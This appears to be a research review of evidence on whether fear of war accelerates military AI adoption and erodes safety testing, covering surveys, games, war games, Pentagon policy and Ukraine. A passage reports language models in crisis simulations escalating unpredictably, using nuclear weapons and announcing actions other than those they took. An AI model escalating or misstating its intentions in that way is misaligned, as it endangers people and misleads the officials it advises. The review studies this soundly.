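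Countries can become more likely to adopt a weapon because it is easier to buy, even if their fear of war hasn't changed. Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Fuhrmann tracked the spread of armed drones up to 2019 in *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022). After China began to export them around 2011, non-democracies became much more likely to acquire them. The United States had been reluctant to sell such drones, so these governments may have wanted them for years before China offered them.

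No comparable study of military AI seems to exist yet, and one would be difficult to carry out. Researchers can count aircraft, but the same model of drone may fly with or without software that picks out targets, and governments seldom disclose which version they use. Budgets are a poor substitute because armed forces label very different projects as AI. Public strategies and announcements are easier to count, but they may reflect what a government wants its rivals to believe more than what its soldiers can use.

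### Competition and the speed of technology

*Technological Change and the International System* (2021), by Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, examines how quickly countries adopted a broad range of new technologies over the past two hundred years. Adoption was faster when power was spread among several countries than when a few dominated. Milner and Solstad argue that competition makes leaders fear falling behind and becoming vulnerable to attack, so governments promote new technology. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in adoption, which makes it less likely that the technology caused the competition.

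However, the world has only one distribution of power in any year, and it rarely changes much, so two centuries of data contain few large shifts. Many other things changed at the same time as those shifts. A competitive world also isn't necessarily a tense one. The early Cold War was very tense, although two countries held much of the world's power. Most of the technologies in the data have civilian uses, so the study provides better evidence about technologies like railways and telephones than about weapons.

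Fear can also slow technology down. Caldara and Iacoviello found that American investment and employment fell after a rise in geopolitical risk, and that both threats and acts contributed to the fall. Investment fell further in the industries most exposed to the risk. If commercial companies produce most of the advances in AI, a war scare could bring them military contracts but make private investors more cautious.

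Government research money can make up for some of that caution. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries in rich countries and firms in France. They used changes in defence research budgets, because these depend more on politics and security than on how promising an industry is. A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by roughly 5 per cent. If fear of war increases defence research budgets, it may therefore speed up privately funded research too.

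The largest case is the American research effort of the Second World War. *America, Jump-started* (2023), by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which spent about half a billion dollars on radar, medicines and other wartime technology. Places that received more of this work became centres of invention, and the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. The money also shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the office had funded.

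Gross and Sampat compared places within one country that all went through the same war. Their results show that concentrated funding had lasting effects, but not how much later radar would have improved without the war. Some of the scientists would otherwise have invented other things, so part of the gain in military technology was offset by losses in other fields. The effort began before the United States entered the war, when Roosevelt set up a committee for defence research in June 1940. But most of the money came after Pearl Harbor, as it did for the atomic bomb and the Allied biological weapons programmes.

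### From arms races back to war

Statistical work on whether arming makes war more likely began with *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), in which Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Wallace had counted the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of countries, which inflated the number of arms races that ended in war. Paul Diehl's reanalysis (1983) merged such cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war.

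In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl then considered whether rivalry explained the link between arms races and war, since arms races mostly take place between long-standing rivals, who are also more likely to fight. They found that rivalry explained only part of the link, because arms races were still associated with war among rivals. They found no such association among states that weren't rivals.

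This gives some support to the idea that weapons add to the tension that produced them. If it is right, a new weapon is more dangerous between India and Pakistan than between two countries with few disputes. But even within a rivalry, both sides may arm because they already expect a war, which would fit Charles Glaser's argument. These studies also measure war, so they leave out arms races that made both sides more afraid without leading to war.

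### Safety standards

There is almost no statistical evidence that threatened states accept lower safety standards. None of the studies above measures how thoroughly a government tested a weapon before putting it into service. Kempkey and colleagues considered the related question of whether wars involving smaller powers would lead to the hasty deployment of unsafe AI. They assigned rough probabilities to the other dangers they studied, but thought the evidence on this one was too speculative for even approximate numbers. They argued that the answer depends on the trade-off between safety and speed and on how much armed forces value reliable weapons.

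Accident records are the closest thing to data on this question. The US Department of Defense lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, nearly all of them before 1969. For much of the 1960s, the air force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock because it feared a surprise attack. It ended these flights after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium.

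Fear clearly led the government to accept the danger of these flights. However, more flights lead to more accidents even if crews are just as careful, so the number of accidents can't show that standards fell. Later bombs were also safer, and missiles took over part of the bombers' role. Both changes would have reduced accidents even if tension had stayed the same.

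## Experiments and simulated crises

Nobody can assign threats to governments at random, so researchers have experimented with members of the public, military officers, students and language models instead.

### Surveys that change the threat

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reported two survey experiments with Americans. In one, people were significantly more willing for the United States to develop autonomous weapons after reading that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In the other, people were much more willing to use such weapons if this would protect American troops.

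The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), she criticised Horowitz's experiments as a test of what people think is right. Horowitz's reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defended comparing people who read about a threat with people who did not. Carpenter's criticism matters less here because the question is how much a threat changes people's answers, not whether those answers reflect what they think is right.

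Opinion polls have found a similar shift. In a 2018 Brookings survey, 30 per cent of internet users wanted AI developed for warfare, and 45 per cent did if adversaries were already developing it. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that support for AI-enabled weapons in a Gallup poll rose from 39 to 53 per cent if other nations developed them first. Gallup questioned 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The increases were almost the same, at 15 and 14 points, although the polls used different wording. However, both polls seem to have asked the same people both questions, so respondents could easily guess which fact was supposed to change their minds.

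Gallup found that 32 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons even if other nations built them first. Horowitz therefore overstated the point when he said in a lecture that moral qualms go away once adversaries have the technology, as reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that support for autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were developing them, but also when they learned that allies were. An ally's weapons are not much of a threat, so some of the increase probably comes from a wish to keep up, or from a belief that the weapons must work if other countries want them, rather than from fear. News of foreign competition did not change support for international limits on military AI. Like the states in the assurance game, many people may therefore want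 their country to have the weapons unless everyone gives them up.

These studies vary what other countries are building, but not how likely war is. In the survey experiment *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and gave them information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. The risk of error affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. This experiment comes slightly closer to varying the threat of war, but both enemies were dangerous, so it did not compare a frightening situation with a calm one. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, presented at a conference in April 2026,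 varies how threatened Americans feel, but it measures whom they blame for civilian deaths, not which weapons they want to build.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan. The survey did not randomly assign threats to respondents, so its results are only correlations. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI more. But across the nine countries, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, ahead of hawkish views about military force. Enthusiasm for civilian technology may therefore do more than fear to make the public accept military AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

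Officers have more influence than the public over which weapons enter service. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in a new AI system. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions randomly varied nine features of the system and its results, including which other country had adopted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features changed average trust as follows.

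| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian casualties | Lowest | −0.31 |
| Fully autonomous operation | Shared control with a human | −0.09 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Adoption by China or Russia | Adoption by Saudi Arabia | No significant change |

Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more if adversaries used it too. Instead, some said they were less confident in such a system, and one pointed out that China might also have developed ways to defeat it. This fits the argument that commanders want weapons that work, whatever the enemy has. But all the officers read about a war that had already begun, so there are no peacetime answers to compare with theirs. They also judged a finished system and did not have to choose between fielding it now and testing it for another year.

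### Games that separate fear from greed

People who answer surveys lose nothing if they choose badly. In laboratory games they can lose real money, although only a little.

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) devised a game in which two players each have some money and a button. Pressing the button costs a player a small sum, takes a much larger sum from the other player and stops that player from striking back. If neither presses it, both keep all their money. Many participants attacked, and greed cannot have been their motive, because an attacker never receives what the victim loses.

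If striking costs 100 and being struck costs 1,000, a player who cares only about money and can always strike in time should strike when the chance of being attacked is above 10 per cent. Even someone who is 85 per cent sure that the other player is peaceful should therefore attack. But Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes staying passive as clearly the better choice, because neither player had a reason to strike in the first place.

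Attackers could also be acting out of spite. Researchers can test for this by giving only one player an attack button, so that player has nothing to fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a study of 176 participants, found that people attacked out of fear, not spite.

The results for groups are less consistent. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk found that defensive intentions motivated groups to strike first as well as to retaliate. But in the first of three experiments in Song's *Preemptive Strikes or not* (2023), people who faced a possible attack from another group felt intense fear without becoming more likely to strike. Measuring fear is therefore not enough to predict aggression, even in a simple game.

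*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment that paired 228 Australian students for a 13-round arms-race game. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy one rocket for AU$1. A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all previous earnings and 90 per cent of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. The instructions called rockets "tokens" and a strike "deactivation" to avoid encouraging players to act like generals.

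Players earned nothing from owning rockets and gained nothing from their victims when they attacked. Players who cared only about money, and trusted each other to reason the same way, would therefore have bought no rockets and never attacked. The students did otherwise in all four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 | AU$7.22 |
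| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 | AU$3.27 |

In the visible version, 12 of the 29 pairs bought a rocket every round and never fought. Players who avoided a strike in that version spent an average of AU$10.38 out of a possible AU$12. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as one player had a lead.

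Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer because nobody could be sure of winning, but it did not reduce spending, since players still wanted protection. The student who made one of the three strikes in the hidden version said it was a mistake. Trade also reduced strikes. In the version with trade, the two players bargained each round over how to split AU$7, which was always more than their usual earnings combined. If they agreed, they received their shares instead of those earnings, so they had more to lose from ruining their partner. They still spent about as much on rockets as players with the same unequal start who could not trade.

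Fear does not explain every strike. Three of the 13 strikes in the visible version came in the last round, when no future threat remained to prevent. Saving money could explain some of the early strikes. A player who expected to buy a rocket every round could attack in the second round for AU$1.50 and avoid spending about AU$10 more. Fear would still play a part, since rockets were only worth buying if the other player might attack, but such a strike resembles a preventive war more than a panic.

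More destructive arms can also lead to restraint. In *The Costs of Conflict*, players first bought arms and then decided repeatedly whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when larger arsenals made fighting more destructive than when the damage did not depend on arms.

These games show that people will arm and attack out of fear even when there is nothing to win, but not whether fear makes people hurry. Every rocket in Abbink and colleagues' game was available from the first round and worked perfectly, so nobody could get one sooner by testing it less. The players were also students making quick decisions alone, whereas a weapons programme involves many officials over several years.

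### War games with people

War games put more experienced people in situations closer to those that governments face. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023), describes a nuclear crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that an enemy might be able to disable their nuclear command network with a cyberattack. Others learned that they could do this to the enemy. The researchers compared how the teams behaved.

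Fear of a cyberattack encouraged some teams to delegate launch authority in advance or experiment with automating it, but it did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union had done much the same when it built Perimeter because it feared a strike on its leadership. Teams that were confident they could disable the enemy's network were more dangerous, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

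This is some of the best experimental evidence that fear can lead people to add automation to nuclear command. But the players learned of a particular weakness in their defences that automation might help to fix, and all of them were already in a crisis. The game is therefore weak evidence on whether a general expectation of war would have the same effect. The players also did not have to build the automated system, wait for it or deal with its faults.

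In Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018, players represent governments and AI companies over several imagined years and decide how much effort to put into making their AI more powerful and how much into making it safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games. They found that races between teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended on cooperation. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain.

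The race models, in which rivals neglect safety to avoid losing, would predict something similar. However, the organisers did not run the same game with teams that had no reason to fear each other, so the results cannot show how much rivalry reduced the teams' spending on safety. The lessons come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, who may have remembered the most dramatic games best. One purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules already assume that such risks exist and that players can do something about them.

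### Language models as players

A war game with officials takes months to organise, and a group that has played it once knows what to expect the next time. Researchers can run a game with language models hundreds of times and change one detail of the crisis each time.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an imaginary country for 14 turns. They could negotiate, trade, build up their forces or attack. Some simulations began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no conflict.

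All five models tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and they entered arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Escalation occurred even in simulations that began peacefully. The models may have armed because they had learned from stories about international rivalry that countries usually do, or because so many of the actions available to them were military. Developers have since replaced all five models.

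For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. In each turn a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The game sometimes made the action more severe than the model had chosen, to represent accidents.

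At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit and won none of them. In games with a known time limit, it escalated much more and won three-quarters of the time.

The effect of the deadline is the most relevant result here, because a government that thinks its position will soon become hopeless is under similar pressure. But the study had only 21 games divided among three models, and a deadline is not the same as fear of an attack. The models also started with nuclear weapons, so the study tested how they used weapons in a crisis and did not measure how tension affects the speed of a weapons programme. The 95 per cent figure also depends on the rules, and might have been much lower in a game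 with more rewards for compromise or fewer nuclear options.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and asked language models to simulate teams of such experts in the same crisis. The simulated teams broadly agreed with the experts, but they differed on several choices and could be more aggressive. A model that usually gives the same answer as an expert may do so for different reasons, and the agreement might not hold in a more frightening scenario.

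Simulations like these are useful for learning how a model might advise a government, or act on its behalf, when tension is high. An official who consults a model that readily escalates may receive worse advice in a crisis than in peacetime. The simulations are weaker evidence about how governments behave, because a model has no cities to lose, colleagues to persuade or laboratory to fund. Even a thousand runs of the same model show only how that model behaves.

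### A better test

None of these studies tests Clare's claim that people who expect a war will accept a more dangerous weapon to have it sooner. An experiment could test this fairly directly by giving officers and procurement officials the same description of a rival, but telling half of them that war within five years is very unlikely and the other half that it is quite likely. Everyone would then choose between two versions of an AI targeting system, for example one ready in 12 months with a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault and one ready in 24 months with a 5 per cent chance.

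Varying the delay would show how many months each group will wait for the safer system. If officials in the calm group would wait up to 20 months longer and those in the threatened group only 8, the threat would have shortened the acceptable delay by 12 months. This difference would be a rough measure of acceleration, in the same units historians use. Researchers should also separately vary whether the rival is developing the same system. Otherwise they could not distinguish fear of war from a wish to keep up with the rival, which is the main weakness of the existing surveys.

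If 40 per cent of the calm group and 55 per cent of the threatened group chose the earlier system, a difference about as large as the shifts in the American polls, the experiment would need roughly 350 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is a lot of officers, but war colleges in several countries could each provide some. Chinese officers would be the most valuable participants and probably the hardest to recruit.

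Teams should make some of the decisions, because a member who worries about accidents might restrain one who worries about the enemy. Participants should also have to deal with the results of their choices later in the exercise, including any faults in the system they chose. Otherwise an officer can choose the faster system without facing any consequences, which nobody responsible for a real system can do.

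## Military AI under war and rivalry since 2022

Officials who run military AI programmes already have to choose between faster systems and safer ones. Since 2022 they have made that choice during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, rivalry between the United States and China and, from 28 February 2026, an American war with Iran. Their orders are often public, but it is usually much harder to find out what they bought, how well they tested it and whether people still choose the targets.

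### The memorandum of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made the clearest official statement on safety and speed in its AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. He also told staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

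Hegseth ordered that the armed forces have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and that this be a main criterion in choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the things that can block progress, alongside contracting and hiring. Programmes must report how quickly they deploy AI and how much people use it, but the unclassified text does not require them to report errors or accidents.

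The board's power could matter most for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, reviews by senior officials before development and again before deployment. The directive is policy, not law, so the board could apparently waive parts of it. Hegseth did not mention the directive, and the public does not know whether the board has waived any of it.

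Whether 30 days is enough to test a model depends on what the model will do. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. They can run that many if the software only sorts messages and a computer can check the answers, but they cannot fly that many realistic drone missions. The next model may also arrive before they have finished testing the first.

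The memorandum shows a government openly accepting more risk to move faster, but it is weaker evidence that fear of war was the reason. Hegseth wrote it seven weeks before the war with Iran, so the war cannot explain it. He named no enemy, did not claim that a war was near, and described a race "fueled by" commercial innovation. He told people to act as if they were at war, but that does not mean he expected one.

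In May 2025, before he wrote the memorandum, he also cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half, saying that the office duplicated other work and cost too much. The cut probably made the Pentagon less able to find faults, but a wish for a smaller bureaucracy would explain it just as well as fear of a rival would.

### What the Pentagon carried out

The most visible change has been the spread of chatbots. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. It opened a month before the memorandum, though Hegseth's orders may have helped it grow. Its uses range from office tasks to planning combat operations. There appear to be no public figures on how often new models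 reach the armed forces within 30 days.

The US Navy and Marine Corps later adopted Hegseth's judgement about risk in their own strategy. According to The Decoder, the strategy calls for language models on warships that keep working when an enemy cuts the ships' communications. An "AI War Council" would approve in advance how the rules on sharing data and deploying AI will change in wartime. Staff would measure the average time between collecting data and acting on it.

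A crew that has lost contact with the shore cannot ask the model's developers about a strange answer or receive a correction, so imperfect alignment matters more on such a ship than in an office. The strategy had been in preparation for more than a year, so the navy's interest in AI came before Hegseth's memorandum. Many of its measures were due by December 2026, which is too recent to judge the results. One navy program has reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, a saving that commanders would welcome in peacetime too.

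Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A new command can bring funding to a technology and let officers build careers around it, but creating one does not itself produce a weapon.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum also ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, refused. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.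 Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This objection came from the supplier, although Michael Horowitz's view that commanders want weapons that work suggests it would come from officers. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. When the company refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence work.

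The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode.

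Two courts ruled differently on two separate designations. In August the California court ruled that one was unlawful retaliation against a critic. It found that the Pentagon's continued negotiations with Anthropic immediately afterwards were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence it through updates. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

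War made the appeals judges more cautious about restraining the Pentagon. In April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

The dispute is weaker evidence that officials put speed first. The Pentagon excluded a supplier whose model had what Hegseth called "exquisite capabilities", and then had to replace that model in its own systems. It seems to have cared more about control than about getting the best software quickly. After the talks collapsed, it reportedly used Claude to analyse targets and plan strikes in the war with Iran. OpenAI soon agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It says it has similar limits and enforces them through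 its contract and technical safeguards.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic did not allow battlefield management or weapons development. His claim is hard to reconcile with the California court's account, in which Anthropic insisted on only two limits.

Removing the limits would not necessarily have produced autonomous weapons sooner. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a large language model is poorly suited to steering a drone. The change would have mattered more if the Pentagon wanted a model like Claude to direct many weapons at once, with nobody approving each attack.

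### From a parade in Beijing to a factory in Ohio

In September 2025 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un watched a military parade in Beijing that included several drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets. American officials concluded that their own programme for such drones was behind China's and pressed defence companies to work faster. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian company, began making similar drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian reconstructed these events in *US, China race to build AI weapons* from interviews with American officials, one of whom said Anduril's early start was part of an effort to close the gap.

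The parade cannot have started the American programme, because the US Air Force had chosen Anduril to develop such an aircraft in April 2024 and the company had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. If the early start was entirely a reaction to the parade, the parade sped up the programme by three months. Some of that may have had nothing to do with China, because Anduril was competing for orders and had its own reasons to finish early.

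The officials were also reacting to a parade. Governments choose what to display, and an aircraft on the back of a lorry may be years from service. Khrushchev made the United States overestimate his missiles in much the same way. The unnamed officials who described a gap belonged to institutions that would receive more money if Congress believed the gap existed.

Fear of China has not always been enough to get drones delivered on time. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset the size of China's forces. The programme had funding, but according to press reports it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, because some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or slow to make.

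### China's programmes and their obstacles

The best public evidence about China comes from its own documents. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), they estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which they considered roughly comparable to American spending. Much of the money went on analysing intelligence, maintaining equipment and guiding unmanned vehicles.

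According to The Decoder, Georgetown researchers have since analysed thousands of the Chinese military's requests for bids and found that it wanted AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships, finding targets on land, at sea and in space, and spreading disinformation with fake videos. The requests show a broad effort, but they do not prove that anyone can build the systems officers want.

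Chinese specialists have been frank about the difficulties. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, read 59 Chinese-language articles by defence experts. The experts worried about poor military data, weak sensors and communication networks, inadequate testing and computers that an enemy could attack. They also doubted whether commanders could trust AI systems that nobody can fully explain. Many thought China was behind the United States. However, they wrote before the recent advances in language models, and experts who want funding have a reason to dwell on their country's weaknesses.

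Officials in Washington and specialists in China have therefore both thought their own side was behind in some part of the competition. Both could be right, since one country may lead in building drones and the other in software. Right or wrong, either belief could encourage the risk-taking described in the race models. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents. If the United States wants the same thing, each side's gains in speed give the other less time to check its AI systems' recommendations.

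American fear of China also slows Chinese AI. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the restrictions, so his estimate is not impartial. The limits may slow Chinese military AI in the short term, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that they need their own chip industry for a future conflict.

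### What Ukraine and Russia have deployed

Jamming is probably the main reason drones in Ukraine use AI. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and the drone often misses if jammers break the radio link in the last few hundred metres. Engineers have responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has selected and completes the attack without a signal.

In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that this kind of guidance can raise the share of drones that hit their target from between 10 and 20 per cent to about 70 or 80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed for each hit from almost seven to fewer than one and a half. Commanders therefore have a reason to want this software whatever they think about AI in general.

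Drones with AI were still unusual when Bondar wrote, making up roughly half a per cent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine produced in 2024. She found that people still chose the targets and that Ukraine had no fully autonomous system in regular combat use, although its officials hoped to remove soldiers from more of the work. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out some attacks without human supervision, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

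Russia has moved in the same direction. American officials told Frenkel and colleagues that it is building Lancet drones that can circle and pick their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a captured Russian drone, the V2U, which contained a commercial Nvidia computer and could reportedly search for targets by itself. The computer is powerful enough for that, but its presence does not show that the drone ever attacked without a person's approval. Ukraine may also have had a reason to overstate the drone's abilities, because it wanted Western governments to stop such chips reaching Russia.

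Both armies also have a simpler way to counter jamming, which is to fly some drones that trail a thin optical fibre many kilometres long. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. These drones became common in 2024 and 2025 and left the pilot in full control. An urgent military problem can therefore speed up autonomy, but it also leads armies to adopt simpler solutions.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack several air bases deep inside Russia, destroying or damaging bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones but that AI took over when some of them lost their signal. The software did not decide to attack the bombers, but fairly cheap AI helped a country without nuclear weapons damage a nuclear power's arsenal, and other nuclear powers will have noticed.

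Ukraine's rapid progress is better evidence for the effect of war than for the effect of fear of war. Ukraine had good reason to fear a larger Russian attack after 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in the east. Yet it entered 2022 with few armed drones, mostly Turkish, and almost none of the drone industry it later built. It made far more progress in two years of full-scale war than in the previous eight years. Cheap electronics improved over the same period, but not by enough to explain such a sudden change.

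### How battlefield data spreads

Countries that fear a war can improve their military AI with data from a country already at war. Engineers train targeting software on pictures of real vehicles under camouflage, in smoke and in bad weather, and such pictures are hard to collect in peacetime. In December 2024 the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters that it had stored two million hours of footage since 2022. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2026 that Ukraine would let its allies train AI on its combat data.

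Ukraine gains help and influence by sharing this data, and its allies get a better product sooner. Western companies also send equipment to the front and use soldiers' reports to improve it. Russia has built a large domestic industry around an Iranian attack drone, and Ukrainian intelligence officials say it is now helping North Korea make the same type. Kempkey and colleagues had this kind of spread in mind when they judged that smaller wars speed up competition in military AI.

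Data from Ukraine will not suit every war. Software trained to recognise Russian tanks in fields may do badly with Chinese ships at sea, and crews on both sides keep changing their camouflage and tactics. A country that buys a "battle-tested" system out of fear may get one that was tested in a different kind of fighting from the kind it will face. The American memorandum presents two decades of combat data as a strength, but much of that data comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no modern air force or navy.

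### Is it an arms race yet?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. An independent estimate had put the Pentagon's AI research at about $5 billion in the 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of its total spending. Countries in an arms race normally put far more of their effort into the weapons. Stephen Clare relied on this argument in 2022.

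Later budgets give different answers depending on what one counts.

| What the money is for | Amount | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, 2020 | About $5 billion | 0.7% |
| Autonomous systems, 2026 request | About $13 billion | 1.4% |
| Software within that request | About $1.2 billion | 0.1% |
| Autonomous warfare group, 2027 request | More than $50 billion | More than 3% |

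The first two figures count different things, so they don't show that the share has doubled. Most of the 2026 request was for aircraft, boats and other vehicles, while Scharre's figure was for research on AI. If only the software counts, spending looks smaller than it did in 2020. Including data centres, or the office software on GenAI.mil, would give a larger number. Frenkel and colleagues note that the total is hard to track because the Pentagon has spread the money over many programmes.

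The 2027 request is a much larger change. Congress had to approve it, and some of the money may pay for drones that other parts of the budget used to cover. If the Pentagon spends most of it, Scharre's argument from small budgets will be hard to maintain for autonomous weapons, though it could still hold for AI as a whole.

A budget also cannot show whether the two sides are responding to each other, and China does not publish its spending on military AI. The reaction to the parade is one reported response by one country, and it concerned a programme that was already running. The United States is building up unusually fast, but there is not yet enough evidence to say how much of this is a response to China and how much comes from watching the war in Ukraine.

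In his 2019 Foreign Affairs essay on the dangers of a perceived race, Scharre was more worried about safety than about budgets. Hegseth's memorandum, which refers to "the AI arms race", comes close to what Scharre predicted. There is still no documented case in which officials cut a test short because of a rival and then deployed a faulty weapon.

### How much commercial progress explains

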